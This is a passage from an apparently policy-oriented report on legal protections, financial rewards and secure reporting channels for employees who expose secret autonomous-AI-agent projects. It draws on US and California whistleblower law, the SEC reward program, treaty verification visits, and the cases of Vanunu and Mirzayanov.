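The bill protects employees who report a danger only if they also report that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to delete those words. They argue that the condition would require the employee to prove both the danger and the poor response, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. Managers of a secret agent project, for example, could hold one safety meeting about the agent and claim to have responded.

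The bill would give a successful complainant their job back and twice their lost pay, with interest. Gitau and colleagues note that the bill does not mention shares, and that courts have not settled whether lost pay includes shares an employee does not yet own. They cite self-reported median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. If a court counted only the cash, the doubled award would roughly equal the total pay the engineer had lost.

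The bill had not become law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defense bill was still a draft on December 8 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Bills that Congress does not pass lapse when a new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, but that their plans for AI are still unclear.

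Other proposals could strengthen or weaken employees' position. The three bills for a federal AI regulator, proposed by early December, would create new rules for developers, and employees could then report breaches of them. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict, so covered employees could lose their special protection unless Congress replaced it. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to remain in force because it is a general employment law.

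### What a tool-only rule would change

If Congress made it a crime to build an autonomous agent, the engineer would have stronger protection in California. The project would violate a federal statute, so section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it to the government and reasonably believed that it existed. The employee would not have to predict that the project would cause 50 deaths.

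Section 1102.5 refers to statutes, rules and regulations but does not mention treaties, so a court might decide that it does not protect an employee who reports a breach of a treaty alone. To secure that protection, Congress would need to write the treaty's prohibition into American law as well.

The law would also have to name the international authority as a lawful recipient. New York's definition of a public body lists only American institutions, and the only recipients SB 53 names outside the company are the state attorney general and federal authorities. An engineer who sent evidence directly to an international Verifier could lose the protection they would have had if they had sent it to the attorney general. Rotblat wanted national law to make reporting to an international body a right and a duty, which would solve this problem.

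Congress could also make it illegal to leave a training run out of the company's declarations. Section 1102.5 would then protect an engineer who reported an undeclared run without knowing what it was for.

A ban would do less for people who are not employees, as the next table shows. Its last column assumes that Congress has passed both the ban and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in its current form.

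| Person who learns of the project | Protected in California today? | Protected in California after a federal ban? | Protected under the federal bill after a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the project | Only if the company has broken another law | Yes | Yes |
| Member of the safety team | Also for a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractor | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |
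| Employee of an outside testing organization | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
| Engineer who has left the company | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The gap in the third row matters because companies often use contractors for safety tests. Some contractors might persuade a court that they were really employees. Section 1102.5 also treats some companies as the employer of workers supplied by a labor agency, which might help a contractor who grades records of an AI agent's work.

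Outside testers are harder to protect because they don't work for the developer. A developer may give a research organization access to an unreleased model, and the organization's staff might discover that the developer had hidden an ability or misreported a test. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone to whom a developer has given access under a written agreement. The developer could still end the partnership, which would punish the whole organization for one person's report. Gitau and colleagues' proposal to count organizations as protected "persons" is partly an answer to this.

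A company can retaliate against former workers by suing them, giving them bad references or withholding shares. New York law, the EU directive and the federal bill expressly include former workers. SB 53 does not mention them. Section 1102.5 protects people from punishment for reports they made in an earlier job, but does not clearly cover reports they make after leaving.

### Confidentiality agreements and the disputes at OpenAI and DeepMind

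A nondisclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it relies only on public facts. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign both or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, report that OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

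In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. Later laws and bills address part of this complaint. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and the federal bill would make any waiver of the rights it grants unenforceable. Neither would protect someone who went to a newspaper, so employees who wanted to warn the public would still depend on the company's goodwill.

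An unenforceable agreement can also silence people who do not know it is unenforceable or cannot afford to find out in court. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to copy a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that forbids companies to impede reports. Under that rule, the commission can act against a contract even if no employee has tried to report.

In November 2026, some Google DeepMind staff again raised the issue of confidentiality terms, complaining about the company's restrictions. Many of its researchers work in London, where the law is more favorable to them in one respect. British employment law cancels any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern a danger to health or safety. But like the American laws, it protects reports to an employer or regulator much more strongly than reports to the press.

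Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a company has retaliated. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It said they had mishandled information, but the researchers said they had been working within their mandates.

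Both sides in the October dispute could be sincere, because a safety researcher's job may involve collecting sensitive evidence and sharing it with colleagues, and the limits of that job may be vague. SB 53 would protect the researchers only if they had reported a danger or violation to one of the recipients it lists. If they had, and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Without such a report, the dismissals would not count as whistleblower retaliation under the law, even if the researchers had stayed within their mandates.

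An engineer collecting evidence of a secret agent project would face a similar risk. Training logs and code would be much more useful to a Verifier than an unsupported claim, but copying them could give the company a separate reason to fire the engineer. A future law could reduce this risk by specifying what evidence employees may take and how they may deliver it.

### The case against broad protection

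The main argument against broad protection is that it could protect theft. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A public disclosure about a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

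Since 2016, American law has given people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a secret AI agent project is still exposed today, because the project may violate no law. Even after a ban, the immunity would not necessarily prevent dismissal. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a company might argue that it was punishing the employee for the leak rather than the report.

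False or malicious reports are another concern. An employee who expected to lose their job might invent a safety complaint to make the dismissal look like retaliation. Existing laws discourage this by requiring employees to have reasonable grounds for their belief. In New York, a court can also order an employee who sues without any basis to pay the employer's legal costs, and the EU directive requires member states to penalize people who knowingly report false information. Stricter penalties might deter more liars, but they would also frighten honest employees who are unsure of their evidence, whom a Verifier most needs to hear from.

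The strongest disagreement is over whether the law should protect staff who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels had failed or would be futile, or when the danger was serious and imminent, but not when the information was classified. Bullock and Arnold think it sensible that the federal bill protects only reports to the government or within the company, because this limits the damage to trade secrets. For detecting covert agent work, the narrower protection would often be enough, because the evidence usually needs to reach a Verifier rather than the public. It would not be enough if the authorities ignored the report or were involved in the project.

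An international Verifier would also make the secrecy problem harder, because its staff might include citizens of rival countries who could pass on what they learned. Governments are unlikely to protect employees who send such information abroad unless the Verifier can check a report while revealing very little of it. For example, the engineer could report only the dates and location of an undeclared training run, and leave the code for inspectors to examine under supervision on the company's premises.

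## Which rewards and reporting channels would bring more reports?

At best, legal protection restores what a whistleblower has lost. A reward can leave the whistleblower better off than a colleague who kept quiet, and a secure channel can keep the employer from learning who made the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on financial markets, offers both, and Scher treats its program as a direct model for exposing secret AI projects.

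### How the SEC pays for information

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected when they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The largest award so far was $279 million in May 2023, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*.

Whistleblowers submit a form with declarations signed under penalty of perjury, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*. They can withhold their names, but the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* states that they can then receive an award only if a lawyer represents them. National Law Review's *Anonymous Whistleblowing to the SEC* cites a 2016 finding that almost a quarter of award recipients had withheld their names.

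If the case succeeds, the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award. The SEC pays more for important information and continuing help, and less to people who delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing. In the year to September 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A treaty authority should likewise reduce awards to people who took part, rather than always refusing them, because the people who know most about a covert agent project are likely to be working on it.

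The SEC does not pay whistleblowers for information it had already asked them to provide. A similar rule under a treaty would give employees a reason to come forward before an inspector questioned them.

Payments vary widely from year to year. Baker and colleagues cite a total of $600 million for 2023, but the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million for the year to September 2026. One award, described in Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026), made up about a third of that total, and the other 64 averaged less than $2 million. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become stingier.

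Awards also depend on how much the agency wins and collects. In fiscal 2026 the SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion, including $343 million in civil penalties. An employee deciding whether to report cannot predict such totals years ahead. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower substantially advanced an investigation but received no payment because the SEC had not collected anything from the violator.

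### Do rewards bring in more reports?

The best-known evidence is a 2010 study in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, and a federal law lets employees who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

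The difference is large, but the study was not an experiment. Health care fraud may be easier for employees to see, since many of them handle bills and patient records. The study also counted only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show what share of all fraud the rewards helped to expose.

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of money, though with much lower stakes. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found in 2020 that rewards made participants significantly more likely to report a fraud. They also tested the common objection that payment "crowds out" moral motives by making a public-spirited act look like a sale, and found no substantial crowding out of the motives that came from expecting other people's approval or disapproval.

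In an earlier study, reported in 2010, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed employees about hypothetical cases of misconduct. They found that when people already felt a strong moral duty to report, a reward could be unnecessary or even make them less willing. The two findings are compatible if a small payment changes how a report looks without making up for what the reporter loses. Many AI researchers are highly paid and worried about the technology, so a reward of a few thousand dollars could be worse than no reward.

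Beri and Baker favor rewards, partly because money helped motivate some of the whistleblowers they studied even though rewards were rarely available. They note that economists such as Yehonatan Givati have tried to design the best reward program, but that these models barely address why people report. Other theoretical work shows that the best policy depends on those motives. No one has measured how AI staff would respond to rewards of different sizes, so any choice of amount is partly a guess.

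An authority can reduce the risk that rewards crowd out other motives by making the money optional. The SEC lets people who don't want an award join its whistleblower program for the extra confidentiality. An engineer who reported a secret project could refuse payment, which would make it harder for the employer to dismiss the report as motivated by greed.

### Would rewards attract false reports?

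The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them, after sending over 14,000 the year before. But the SEC pays only for information that contributes to a successful case, so worthless tips earn nothing. It denied awards to 275 people that year and permanently barred five for making frivolous claims. Dyck and his co-authors found no evidence that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

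Baker and colleagues would likewise pay only when the authority could confirm an allegation independently. This limits what the authority spends on rewards, but employees may still send in weak suspicions in the hope of being right, and checking those takes time. As in the earlier example of countries under a tool-only treaty, even a small rise in the rate of false reports makes each report much less convincing. A reward would have to bring in many more true reports to make up for that.

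Rewards could also tempt an employee to create a violation in order to report it. An engineer with access to a cluster could start an undeclared training run, blame a manager and collect the reward. Reducing rewards for people who took part would make this less profitable, but investigators would still have to find out who ordered the run.

A percentage award can also encourage people to delay reporting, since sanctions tend to grow as a violation continues. Delay is especially harmful if the team is close to completing a banned agent. The authority could pay more for early reports than for late ones.

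### How large would a reward have to be?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An engineer has $2 million at stake, mostly in shares, and a 60 percent chance of losing it after reporting a secret agent project. The expected loss is therefore $1.2 million. The award is 20 percent of the sanction, and the report has a 25 percent chance of leading to one that the authority can collect. If S is the sanction, the expected award exceeds the expected loss when:

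0.25 × 0.20 × S > 0.60 × $2 million

S > $24 million

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | The sanction must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $24 million |
| The award rises from 20% to 30% | $16 million |
| The engineer would give up $500,000 to do the right thing | $14 million |
| The chance of success rises from 25% to 50% | $12 million |
| Anonymity cuts the chance of losing the money from 60% to 10% | $4 million |

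In this example, keeping the engineer's name secret does far more to encourage reporting than raising the award to the SEC's maximum. Competent investigators also matter more than a higher award percentage, because they raise the chance that a report succeeds.

A cautious person would want more than this calculation suggests. If the two risks are independent, the engineer has a 45 percent chance of losing the $2 million and receiving no award, which is the most likely outcome. Even a successful whistleblower may wait years for payment.

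Existing AI fines are much too small to finance such awards. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation. The law offers no rewards, but 20 percent of the maximum fine would be $200,000. With a 25 percent chance of success, the expected award would be $50,000, compared with an expected loss of $1.2 million. A single $1 million fine would also not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million.

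*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends setting fines for retaliation as a proportion of revenue, because AI companies' annual revenue is often above $5 billion. Lawmakers could set fines for breaches of a tool-only rule the same way. A fine of 0.5% of $5 billion would be $25 million, just enough for the engineer in the example.

### Who would pay if the violator were a state?

The SEC pays all of its whistleblower awards with money from violators. Its fund held $318.5 million at the end of September 2025. An international authority could not count on such income, because a government that had hidden an agent project would be unlikely to pay a fine for it, and a whistleblower promised a percentage of an uncollected fine would receive nothing.

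Member states could instead pay into a fund in advance and offer a fixed sum for a confirmed report. With a 25 percent chance of success, the engineer in the example would need an award of more than $4.8 million. That minimum is about half the value of the $1 million award Szilard proposed in 1961, which would be worth roughly $10 million today. A fixed sum would also remove the incentive to wait for the violation to grow.

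If a single rival government financed the awards, the accused state could easily call them bribes. It would have a harder time doing so if the awards came from a fund it had contributed to. Paying someone who still lived in the accused state would remain difficult, since sudden wealth could reveal who had talked. The authority might have to hold the money until the person could leave.

### Who should receive the report?

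An employee needs to report to someone who is independent of the violator, can keep a secret and has the power to act. None of the usual channels is strong in all three respects.

| Channel | Independence from the violator | Secrecy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Low if executives control it | Weak; managers may recognize the details | Can stop the work quickly, if managers want to |
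| Company board | Moderate, unless directors approved the project | Moderate; few people need to know | Can overrule or replace executives |
| National regulator | High if a company acted alone, low if the government was involved | Good if the law and the staff protect names | Can investigate and impose penalties |
| Outside adviser | High | Strong, especially with a lawyer | None directly |
| Press | High where the press is free | Depends on the journalist and on what gets published | Can create public pressure |
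| International body | High, though its staff may come from rival states | Depends on its premises and staff | Can inspect if the treaty allows it, but relies on states for enforcement |

A company hotline works best when a few employees have broken the rule without their managers' knowledge. Ganz and Koch want internal channels to be anonymous and independent of executives and company lawyers, preferably under the board. They also want the company to share disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. This is sensible for ordinary misconduct, but if an officer were running the covert project, that officer could learn what the evidence was within three months. The SEC may pay more to people who report internally before or alongside an official report, but a treaty authority should not offer that incentive.

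Outside advisers are most useful before an insider files a report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer could describe a training setup in general terms and ask whether it looked like agent training. A lawyer could then deliver the report to the authorities without naming the engineer.

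The press can help when officials have ignored a report, but publication warns the organizers and gives them time to delete records. Ganz and Koch do not recommend that American AI laws protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, because they know of no US precedent for such protection.

If a company is hiding a project, a national regulator would usually be the best place for an employee to report it first, because the regulator can act quickly and the law is most likely to protect employees who report to it. An international body is essential when the employee has reason to suspect the government.

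Scher also suggests a method that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. High-risk organizations would regularly submit signed statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no forbidden research was active or planned. An employee who knew of such research but would never call a hotline would then have to lie or refuse to sign. However, the organizers could hide the research from some employees, who would then sign in good faith, so the signatures would be weak evidence unless the Verifier chose who had to sign.

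### A channel for employees under surveillance

Encrypted email and anonymous browsing tools protect messages as they travel across the internet. They don't help if a camera is filming the sender's screen or if someone has tampered with the sender's computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose face-to-face meetings for closely watched employees. Their design could work as follows:

1. The Prover and the Verifier agree on what employees may disclose. An employee could describe a possible violation and say where to look for evidence, but could not hand over models, data or code unless a secure procedure kept them confidential. The two sides also agree on what the Verifier may ask.
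2. The Verifier secures a building, perhaps a small office near the Prover's own.
3. The Verifier checks the Prover's list of relevant employees against publications and social media. It also considers whether the number of people in each role is plausible.
4. The Prover regularly sends those employees to the building. Because many people go, a visit does not show that someone has something to report.
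5. Every visit lasts the same time. Otherwise, a visit of forty minutes among many of ten would single out the person who had talked.
6. Inside, each employee privately checks the Prover's declarations, using the supervised computer described earlier.
7. The employee tells the Verifier about any contradiction or other sign of a violation. Most will have nothing to report and will leave after the same amount of time.

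Routine visits give each potential witness many chances to speak. Suppose that 20 people know about a violation and each makes four visits a year for two years. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of speaking on any visit, the chance that at least one would speak is about 80 percent. If the Prover kept half of them off the list, that chance would fall to 55 percent. With all 20 attending but only a 0.1 percent chance per visit, it would be 15 percent. These numbers are invented too, and a loyal team could bring the real chance close to zero.

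The design's most serious weakness is that a Prover could confide only in loyal accomplices and then safely send them all to the building. Baker and colleagues doubt that rewards, training or a culture that encourages reporting would overcome a determined effort to do this.

The Prover could also leave people off the list or send impostors. The Verifier might catch an impostor by asking questions that someone in the role should be able to answer. Employees who attend could report that a colleague was missing, but only if they knew the colleague, and a secret team at an undeclared site might have no contact with anyone on the list.

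Equal visit lengths keep the Prover from telling who spoke, but an inspection can still narrow down the suspects. If 300 employees visit in a month and inspectors then go straight to a room that only four people knew about, the Prover has four suspects. To protect the source, the Verifier could wait for another round of visits before inspecting, though this gives the project more time. It could also look for the same evidence in its power records or include the room in a wider inspection.

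The agreed limits could also put employees who report at risk. Baker and colleagues expect the Prover to ask employees about their visits to learn whether the Verifier is pressing them for trade secrets. The Prover could use the same conversation to interrogate them about what they reported. The treaty could instead forbid the Prover to question employees about their visits, and let them complain to a neutral official if the Verifier asks improper questions.

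The scheme would be practical for a few hundred researchers but not for every supplier. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people. Four half-hour visits a year by everyone at either company would take 200,000 hours. The Verifier would have to focus on the most relevant staff. Employees whom nobody watched closely could use an anonymous website instead.

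### Who would sort the reports?

In fiscal 2025 the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals (Orrick InfoBytes, 2026), only some of which were whistleblower tips. An AI authority would probably receive far fewer, but it would need people who could tell an illegal training run from a lawful one. Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving reports about AI have ready access to such experts.

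Suppose the authority receives 1,000 reports a year and spends two hours on a first reading of each. If one in ten then needs two investigators for two weeks, the total is about 18,000 hours, or ten full-time staff. Doubling the number of reports dismissed at first reading would require only one more person, but doubling the number investigated would require about nine. A false report from a well-informed liar can therefore take as much staff time as about 80 baseless complaints.

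The people who first read reports could look for facts that the Verifier can check with little effort, such as the date of an undeclared run, and group reports that might share an origin. They should also reply quickly, because many employees who stay silent think nobody will act. Ganz and Koch cite the EU's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. An employee under surveillance could receive that reply most safely during the next routine visit to the secured building.

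## What can an employee do when the violator is their own government?

A treaty can forbid a government to build autonomous AI agents while that government's secrecy laws make it a crime to reveal the work. Both can apply at once because the treaty binds the state rather than individuals. An employee on a secret state project might therefore have to commit a crime to report a violation, and would risk prison if the government identified them.

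Mordechai Vanunu in Israel and Vil Mirzayanov in Russia both revealed secret weapons work, and their governments prosecuted them for it. Their cases also show how hard it can be to tell whether a state has broken a treaty.

### Vanunu and the reactor at Dimona

In 1976 Vanunu became a technician at Israel's secret nuclear research center near Dimona. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that he grew critical of government policy in the early 1980s and that the center's security office questioned him three times in 1984. The center laid him off early in 1985, but his trade union got him his job back. He then secretly photographed the site and left that October.

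In September 1986 Vanunu gave the photographs to *The Sunday Times* in London, and two nuclear experts spent weeks checking his account. His evidence suggested that Israel had enough plutonium for up to 150 nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004) puts analysts' eventual estimate at 100 to 200. Specialists in Britain and the United States already knew about the program, but the public did not know its scale.

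Before the article appeared, an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, posed as an American tourist and lured Vanunu to Rome. Mossad drugged and abducted him there. J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in California, reports that Prime Minister Shimon Peres had ordered Vanunu's arrest abroad. Israel took more than a month to admit that it was holding him. Vanunu revealed the place and date of his abduction by writing them on his hand and holding it against the window of a van.

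An Israeli court tried Vanunu in secret and in March 1988 sentenced him to 18 years for treason, espionage and collecting secret information. He spent 11 of those years in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the government has barred him from leaving Israel, approaching embassies or speaking to foreigners without permission, and he served three more months in 2010 for breaking these rules. After seeing the state's evidence, high court judges accepted that he still had dangerous secrets and wanted to reveal them, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*. Amnesty International's *Israel* (2014) calls that justification spurious because his knowledge was almost 30 years old. In July 2024, Vanunu wrote that the government had renewed the restrictions for another year.

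Israel never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons work did not violate the treaty, but it did break a narrower promise to Norway. In 1959 Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which the Dimona reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction. Israel promised to use it only for peaceful purposes and to let Norway inspect it. *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*, by the director of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned on the issue, describes how the group publicized this promise a month after Vanunu's story. Under pressure from the press, Norway asked Israel to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Israel refused, arguing that nobody could tell Norwegian heavy water from other supplies and that the agency was biased. In 1990 Israel agreed instead to sell 10.5 tons back to Norway, and nobody inspected the plutonium Israel had already made.

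Vanunu's evidence therefore helped Norway to press a legal claim, but the agreement gave him no protection, and Norway refused him asylum. Ynetnews' *Norway rejects Vanunu's asylum request* reports that the formal reason was that he had applied from Israel and not from Norway, but that the responsible minister also cited foreign policy. An Israeli diplomat described asylum for Vanunu as interference in Israel's internal affairs, according to The Irish Times' *Israeli dissident seeks Norway asylum*. Norway agreed to admit him after he had married a Norwegian, as reported in The Local's *Norway agrees to host Israeli nuclear whistleblower* (2017), but Israel still would not let him leave.

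### Mirzayanov and the secret list of secrets

Mirzayanov, a chemist, had headed counterintelligence at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons, so his job had been to protect its secrets. In September 1992, he and fellow chemist Lev Fyodorov published an article about a powerful new nerve agent, one of a group now known as Novichok. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the institute had worked on the agent while the Kremlin was assuring other countries that it had stopped producing such weapons. Clarke (1994), in *Secret trial of Russian scientist*, notes that the article did not name the substance or give its formula.

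Security officers arrested Mirzayanov that October and held him for 12 days. Prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets, which carried two to five years in prison. The government's list of state secrets did not mention chemical weapons. In an article reprinted in Moynihan (1994), *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, the journalist David Wise reported that the prime minister retroactively added them in March 1993. Wise presumed that the government had left chemical weapons off the list to avoid advertising that it had them.

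The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994. Russia's new constitution, adopted a month earlier, forbade courts to apply unpublished laws, but the judges rejected an objection on that ground. Mirzayanov refused to attend and went back to jail for almost a month. On March 11 the prosecutor general closed the case, finding that he had committed no crime. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994) reports that the United States had protested the prosecution and that Russia's foreign minister had said President Yeltsin was eager to see it end. A court awarded Mirzayanov about $15,000 in damages, a ruling that Human Rights Watch's *Russia* called a watershed, but The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* reports that he later lost the money.

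Foreign pressure seems to have helped him more than the constitution did. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, prosecutors relied on unpublished decrees again a few years later in a case against Alexander Nikitin. Nikitin was a former naval officer who had helped Bellona report on nuclear waste.

The American ambassador said it seemed strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about a breach of a treaty obligation, but Russia may not have had such an obligation. The Soviet foreign minister had announced in 1989 that production was over, and Yeltsin had repeated the commitment in 1992, but these were only political promises. A 1990 agreement with the United States to stop production never entered into force. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention less than two weeks before Mirzayanov's article appeared, but Russia didn't sign it until January 1993, and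 it took effect only in 1997.

An AI treaty would probably have a similar gap between signing and entry into force, and a government could use that time to finish a secret project. The treaty would not protect employees who reported the project during the gap unless its protections took effect at signing.

### What secrecy law permits

An employee with a security clearance can lawfully report a secret project in all three countries below, but not to an international body.

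| Country | Main laws | Who may receive a report | Possible prison term for telling an international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Espionage Act of 1917 | Inspectors general and, by a set procedure, Congress's intelligence committees | Up to 10 years per count; much more for spying for a foreign government |
| United Kingdom | Official Secrets Act 1989 | Senior officials, ministers, police and certain oversight bodies | Up to 2 years; up to life for spying for a foreign power |
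| China | Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, and the Criminal Law | Superiors, Communist Party disciplinary bodies and state supervisory bodies | Usually 5 to 10 years; life or death in the gravest cases |

The Espionage Act forbids willfully giving national defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it. It has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and judges have generally not let defendants argue that they had good motives.

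An employee or contractor of an American intelligence agency can instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees who want to contact the committees directly must first notify the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions for doing so securely. This procedure broke down after an intelligence officer complained in August 2019 about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after consulting the White House and the Justice Department. Congress received it about six weeks after the officer filed it.

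In Britain, members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. For other officials and government contractors, prosecutors usually have to show that the disclosure caused or was likely to cause damage. Britain's highest court ruled in 2002 that David Shayler, a former intelligence officer, could not argue that his disclosures were in the public interest. The court reasoned that he could have complained to officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. In 2004, however, prosecutors dropped a case against Katharine Gun, a translator who had leaked an American request for help in spying on UN Security Council delegations.

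China's revised state secrets law, which took effect in May 2024, extended protection to "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. If it is unclear whether information was a state secret, the secrecy authorities decide during the case. An engineer might therefore learn only after being arrested, as Mirzayanov did, that the government considered the information secret. The law also requires citizens to report any leak they discover, which is almost the opposite of the duty Rotblat wanted. Colleagues would have to report the person who talked to the Verifier, not the secret project.

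The approved routes all end inside the state that is breaking the treaty. They can work if an agency has hidden a project from the country's leaders, but are unlikely to if the leaders ordered it. The American route is the strongest of the three because it leads to Congress, a separate branch of government that the president's opponents may control. But committee members must also keep the secret, and some of them may support the project.

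An employee who has tried these routes without success has few ways to reduce the danger. They can consult a lawyer who is cleared to hear the secret, reveal as little as possible, or leave the country before speaking, though Mossad still caught Vanunu eight months after he left Israel.

### The Tshwane Principles

The main standard for reform is the Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information, known as the Tshwane Principles. Twenty-two organizations and academic centers wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts, and finished them in Tshwane, South Africa, in 2013. The principles do not bind governments, but campaigners often cite them, as Amnesty International did in its 2014 appeal for Vanunu.

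The principles would protect officials who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, human rights violations and dangers to public safety, even if the information is classified. Officials should normally report first internally or to an independent oversight body. They could go public if such reporting had failed or would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if there was a serious and imminent danger. They could reveal only as much as was reasonably necessary. Even someone who did not meet these conditions could argue in court that the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm.

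Under one principle that closely fits Vanunu's case, a state's possession of nuclear weapons is a matter of overriding public interest, but the details of how it makes them may not be. Vanunu's main claim would qualify, though some of his photographs might not. Mirzayanov's article would be easier to defend because it left out the formula.

However, the principles do not list breach of an arms-control treaty as a separate kind of wrongdoing. The engineer would have to show that the project was a crime or a danger to public safety. Employees of private companies face the same difficulty under many current whistleblower laws.

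Governments object that an employee knows too little to judge what a disclosure might damage. An engineer who revealed a secret data center, for example, might not know that it also supported lawful military work. Governments also argue that a court can weigh the public interest only after the damage is done, and that proving the damage might require revealing more secrets. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, nevertheless recommended a public-interest defense and an independent commissioner to investigate complaints. The government included neither in the National Security Act 2023.

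These objections are strongest against disclosure to the press and weaker against a confidential report to a body that can compare it with other evidence before acting.

### What an AI treaty could add

Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would address this problem by protecting employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith gave credible information about a violation, along with their families and close associates. Member states could not fire, sue, prosecute or imprison them, or restrict their movement, so prosecuting an engineer under the Espionage Act for such a report would violate the agreement. Employees could report directly to the agreement's technical body, anonymously if they preferred. Member states would offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

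The notes to Article X point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects informants from their own government. They cite American immigration laws as more useful precedents. A 1949 act allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

The promise not to prosecute would need support in national law. British courts apply a treaty only if Parliament has made it part of domestic law, and American courts often require a similar step from Congress. Each country would therefore have to write an exception into its secrecy laws. Rotblat thought states could accept this, because Britain had already agreed that European Community law took precedence over its own. Britain has since left the European Union, which shows that a state can withdraw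 such a concession.

Article X does not include Bohn's proposal to make it a crime to conceal a violation. Under such a law, an employee accused of disloyalty could answer that keeping quiet would have been illegal. But employees who hesitated for a few months would also be criminals, and they might then stay silent to protect themselves. A treaty could avoid this by giving immunity to anyone who came forward before inspectors found the project. A government would be unlikely to prosecute people for concealing its own violation, so the law would matter mainly after a change of government or for employees who traveled abroad.

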